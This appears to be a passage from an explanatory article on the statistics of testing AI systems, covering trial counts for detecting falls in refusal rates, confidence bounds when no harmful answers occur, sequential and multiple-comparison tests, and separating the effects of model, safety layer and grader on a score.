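| 95% to 94% | 8,155 | 6,424 |
| 95% to 93% | 2,210 | 1,741 |
| 95% to 90% | 432 | 341 |
| 95% to 85% | 138 | 109 |

Halving the fall that a test should detect roughly quadruples the number of trials.

These numbers assume that each trial uses a new request. A team that cares only about a fixed set of requests may need fewer trials. Suppose the model always refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and its refusal rate on the other ten falls from 50% to 30%. The overall rate again falls from 95% to 93%, but only the ten unstable requests contribute to the within-item variance. About 900 attempts per version, or nine runs of each request, would be enough. If the team knew in advance which ten were unstable, it could run only those, nine times each, for a total of 90 attempts per version.

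Bjarnason and colleagues made a similar calculation for coding agents, using repeated runs of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a team needs two complete runs of each agent to detect a five-point difference, about nine for a two-point difference and 36 for a one-point difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that these figures depend on the tasks, models and conditions, so a team should measure the spread of its own test first.

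### When no harm appears

A safety test often ends with no harmful answers at all. If a system gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system gives no harmful answers in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.99%, so it could still give about one in every 100. For n trials without a harmful answer, the bound is approximately 3 ÷ n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 such trials.

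Many safety tests are too small for this. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. With one run per prompt and no harmful answers, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 3% for 100 prompts and 0.6% for 500. Sending 30 prompts ten times each makes 300 attempts, but gives little information about how the system handles other prompts.

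Detecting a change in the rate of a rare harm takes even more trials. If the rate triples from 0.1% to 0.3%, a test with 300 trials per version still has a 30% chance of finding no harmful answers in either version. By the two-sided formula above, a team would need about 23,500 trials per version to detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%.

When a team can't run that many trials, it can measure something more frequent that should change along with the harm. If it can see the safety classifier's scores, it can check whether harmful requests now score closer to the threshold. It can also track partial help, which a model may give more often than full compliance. Either measure can reveal a weakening before any fully harmful answer appears, but the team has to check that the measure changes with the harm.

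### Was Mercor's observability drop due to chance?

After Anthropic changed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, the model's score on Mercor's observability tasks fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. To test whether this could be chance, we need to know how many attempts each score represents. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 observability tasks and defines the score as the average over three runs. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* also lists three runs. If Mercor tested Fable this way, each score comes from 300 attempts, and both percentages correspond to whole numbers of passes, 209 in June and 151 after the return.

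If all 300 attempts were independent, the standard error of the drop would be 4.0 points. But three runs of the same task tend to agree. If r is the correlation between them, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × r

which is 3 if the three runs always agree. Each version then has only 100 independent results.

Published results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, give a rough estimate of r. It passed 31.7% of its observability attempts and solved 39% of the tasks at least once. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have solved about 68% at least once. The 31.7% and 39% figures imply that r is between 0.66 and 0.83. The second row of the table assumes that Fable's runs agree to the same extent.

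| Assumption | Standard error of the drop | Size of the drop in standard errors | Chance of a difference this large if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 4.0 points | 4.8 | About 1 in 750,000 |
| Runs of a task agree as often as for Opus 4.6 | 6.1 to 6.5 points | 3.0 to 3.2 | 0.15% to 0.3% |
| Runs of a task always agree | 6.9 points | 2.8 | 0.5% |

Even on the most cautious of these assumptions, chance explains the drop poorly. The size of the drop is much less certain. With the estimate from Opus 4.6, the data are compatible with a fall of 7 to 32 points on observability tasks in general.

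All three rows treat the June and July tasks as separate samples, although they were presumably the same 100 tasks. For those tasks alone, only the variation between runs matters, and the standard error is about 2 points. The simple calculation with 300 independent attempts gives a standard error that is too small for observability tasks in general and too large for these particular 100.

Mercor described the integration score as nearly steady because it fell by only two points. If runs of a task agree about as often as they did for Opus 4.6, that result is compatible with anything from an 11-point rise to a 15-point fall on integration tasks in general. The claim that observability fell more than integration is also less well supported than the claim that observability fell. The two changes differ by 17.3 points, slightly less than two standard errors. Mercor could narrow these ranges by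 comparing each task's results before and after.

A small probability rules out chance as the cause of a drop, but a change in Mercor's harness or in the speed of Anthropic's servers could still have caused it.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay calculates a 95% confidence interval for the system's pass rate and compares it with a required rate. The system passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

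Suppose the requirement is 85% and the system passes 90% of its trials:

| Trials | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

AgentAssay uses a different rule to compare two versions. It reports a regression if the fall is statistically significant and at least δ. It reports a pass if the fall is not significant and the test had enough trials to detect a fall of δ.

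This rule can be too generous. In the example with 2,210 trials per version, an observed fall of 1.1 points would not be significant, so the new version would pass. But the confidence interval for the fall would reach about 2.5 points, more than the two points the team tolerates. A stricter rule passes the new version only if the whole interval lies below the tolerated fall, δ. But if the true fall is close to δ, the test will nearly always be inconclusive, so the team has to decide beforehand whether to release a system after an inconclusive result. For a safety test, it makes sense to hold the release until there is more evidence.

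### Stopping a test early

Repeated trials can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 agent scenarios 100 times each, at $5 to $15 per run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check.

If a team tries to save money by checking an ordinary test repeatedly and stopping when the result becomes significant, it raises the false alarm rate, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks, a nominal 5% rate becomes about 14%.

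Sequential tests allow for this. AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each trial, the tester updates a running total of the evidence, adding

ln(probability of this result if the system has regressed ÷ probability if it has not)

Suppose a system should pass 90% of the time, and the test needs to detect a fall to 80%. The test keeps a running total, starting from zero. Each pass lowers the total by 0.118, and each failure raises it by 0.693. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a missed regression, the system passes the test when the total reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89. Twenty passes in a row from the start are enough to pass the test, and five failures in a row from the start are enough to fail it. If the test hasn't already ended after 27 passes and three failures, the total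 is about −1.1 and the test continues.

This test takes about 54 trials on average, by Wald's formulas, if the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test. (Bhardwaj gives 34 trials for a true rate of 80%, but the paper's own formula gives 54.) It takes longest, about 80 trials on average, when the true rate is near 85% and the evidence favors neither rate.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test used 22 trials instead of 100, a reduction of 78%. The experiments covered four models and three kinds of agent task, with 25 repetitions of each combination tested. But every system passed every trial, so the sequential test always stopped about as early as it could, and the reduction is close to a best case. Bhardwaj had not introduced any regressions, so the experiments don't show how often the method would catch one. Even 22 passes in a row are compatible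 with a failure rate of almost 13%.

Wald's sequential test assumes that the trials are independent and the pass rate stays the same, neither of which is certain on a commercial service. Testers can reduce these problems by starting a new conversation for each trial and mixing trials of the old and new versions in random order. They shouldn't report the pass rate when the test stops as an ordinary estimate, because the test tends to stop after an unusually good or bad streak.

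### Testing many items at once

If a team tests 500 items separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about 25 false alarms when nothing has changed. The worst results can look serious. *WatchPoint* compared another pair of runs with identical first attempts, covering 41 software projects with an average of 20 tasks each, and one project's score fell from 60% to 25%. A team that looked only at that project would probably have looked for a fault.

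AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests. The tester sorts the p-values (each the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed) from smallest to largest. With m tests, the smallest must be at most 0.05 ÷ m, the next at most 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit.

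For example, a team tests four categories of request and gets these p-values:

| Category | p-value | Limit | Report a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | 0.014 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Medicine | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| Mathematics | 0.200 | 0.050 | No |

Without the correction, the team would also have reported medicine.

When a team tests hundreds of items, the correction makes it hard to detect a change in any one of them. Suppose the safety layer blocked none of 20 runs of an item before an update. If the team tests only that item, it can report a change after five blocks in 20 runs. If it tests 500 items, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0001, which requires 11 blocks in 20 runs.

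A team therefore does better to base the release decision on the overall rate and a few categories chosen in advance. The categories are necessary because changes can cancel out in the overall rate, for instance if a new classifier blocks fewer biology questions but more debugging requests. Results for single items can still show where to look. If the team retests the 25 suspicious items with fresh runs, chance alone should make only about one of them look suspicious again.

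### Finding which component changed the score

A significant fall in the score doesn't show whether the model, the safety layer or the grader caused it. A developer who controls all three can find out by changing one at a time. In an invented example, a developer tests a product on 400 harmless questions about security and biology, counting a block as a failure. The score fell from 92% in March to 84% in September, and all three components changed in between.

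1. Keep the questions, the harness, the test machines and the account permissions the same throughout.
2. Rerun the complete March configuration and compare it with the saved March results. If they differ by more than the usual noise, something other than the three components has changed, and the team has to find that first.
3. Run all four combinations of the two models and the two safety layers. Send each question five times per combination, in random order and in new conversations, so that server load and earlier blocks affect all four alike.
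4. Save every answer and grade it with both graders.
5. Have people label a sample of the answers on which the graders disagree.

The team gets these scores:

| Model | Safety layer | March grader | September grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | 92% | 90% |
| March | September | 85% | 83% |
| September | March | 95% | 93% |
| September | September | 86% | 84% |

The September grader scores two points lower in every row, so two of the eight points come from the grader. Comparing both graders with the human labels can show which is more accurate. With the September grader and the March model, the new safety layer lowers the score by seven points, from 90% to 83%. Replacing the March model as well raises it by one point, to 84%. The three changes add up to the eight-point fall.

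The order of the changes matters because the components affect each other. With the September model, the new safety layer causes a fall of nine points instead of seven, possibly because the new model writes more detailed answers, which the new classifier blocks more often. If the team had tested each change separately against the March configuration, it would have found falls of two and seven points and a rise of three, which together explain only six of the eight points.

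Each combination has 2,000 attempts. If the within-item variance is 0.05, the standard error of the difference between two rows is about 0.7 points. The safety layer's effect is then far too large to be chance. The new model's one-point gain behind the September layer could be chance, but a true fall of more than about half a point is unlikely, so the model passes a test that tolerates a two-point fall. The two-point difference between the layer's effects on the two models has a standard error of 1.0, so the team would need more runs to be confident about it.

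Someone testing the product from outside can't combine an old model with a new safety layer, but can still work out where part of a score change came from. Regrading the saved March answers with the September grader shows how much of the change came from the grader. To divide the rest between blocking and accuracy on unblocked attempts, the tester needs the number of blocks in each month. Suppose the safety layer blocked 2% of attempts in March and 10% in September, and that under the September grader, 91.8% of unblocked attempts were acceptable in March and 93.3% in September. At the March accuracy, the extra blocks would have lowered the score by about 7.3 points. The higher September accuracy added back about 1.3.

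This split is only an estimate, because the newly blocked questions may have been harder or easier than the rest. The higher accuracy could even come from the safety layer, if it now blocks questions that the model used to get wrong. The tester can check by comparing accuracy on only the questions that the layer never blocked on either date. If that also rose, the model has probably improved.
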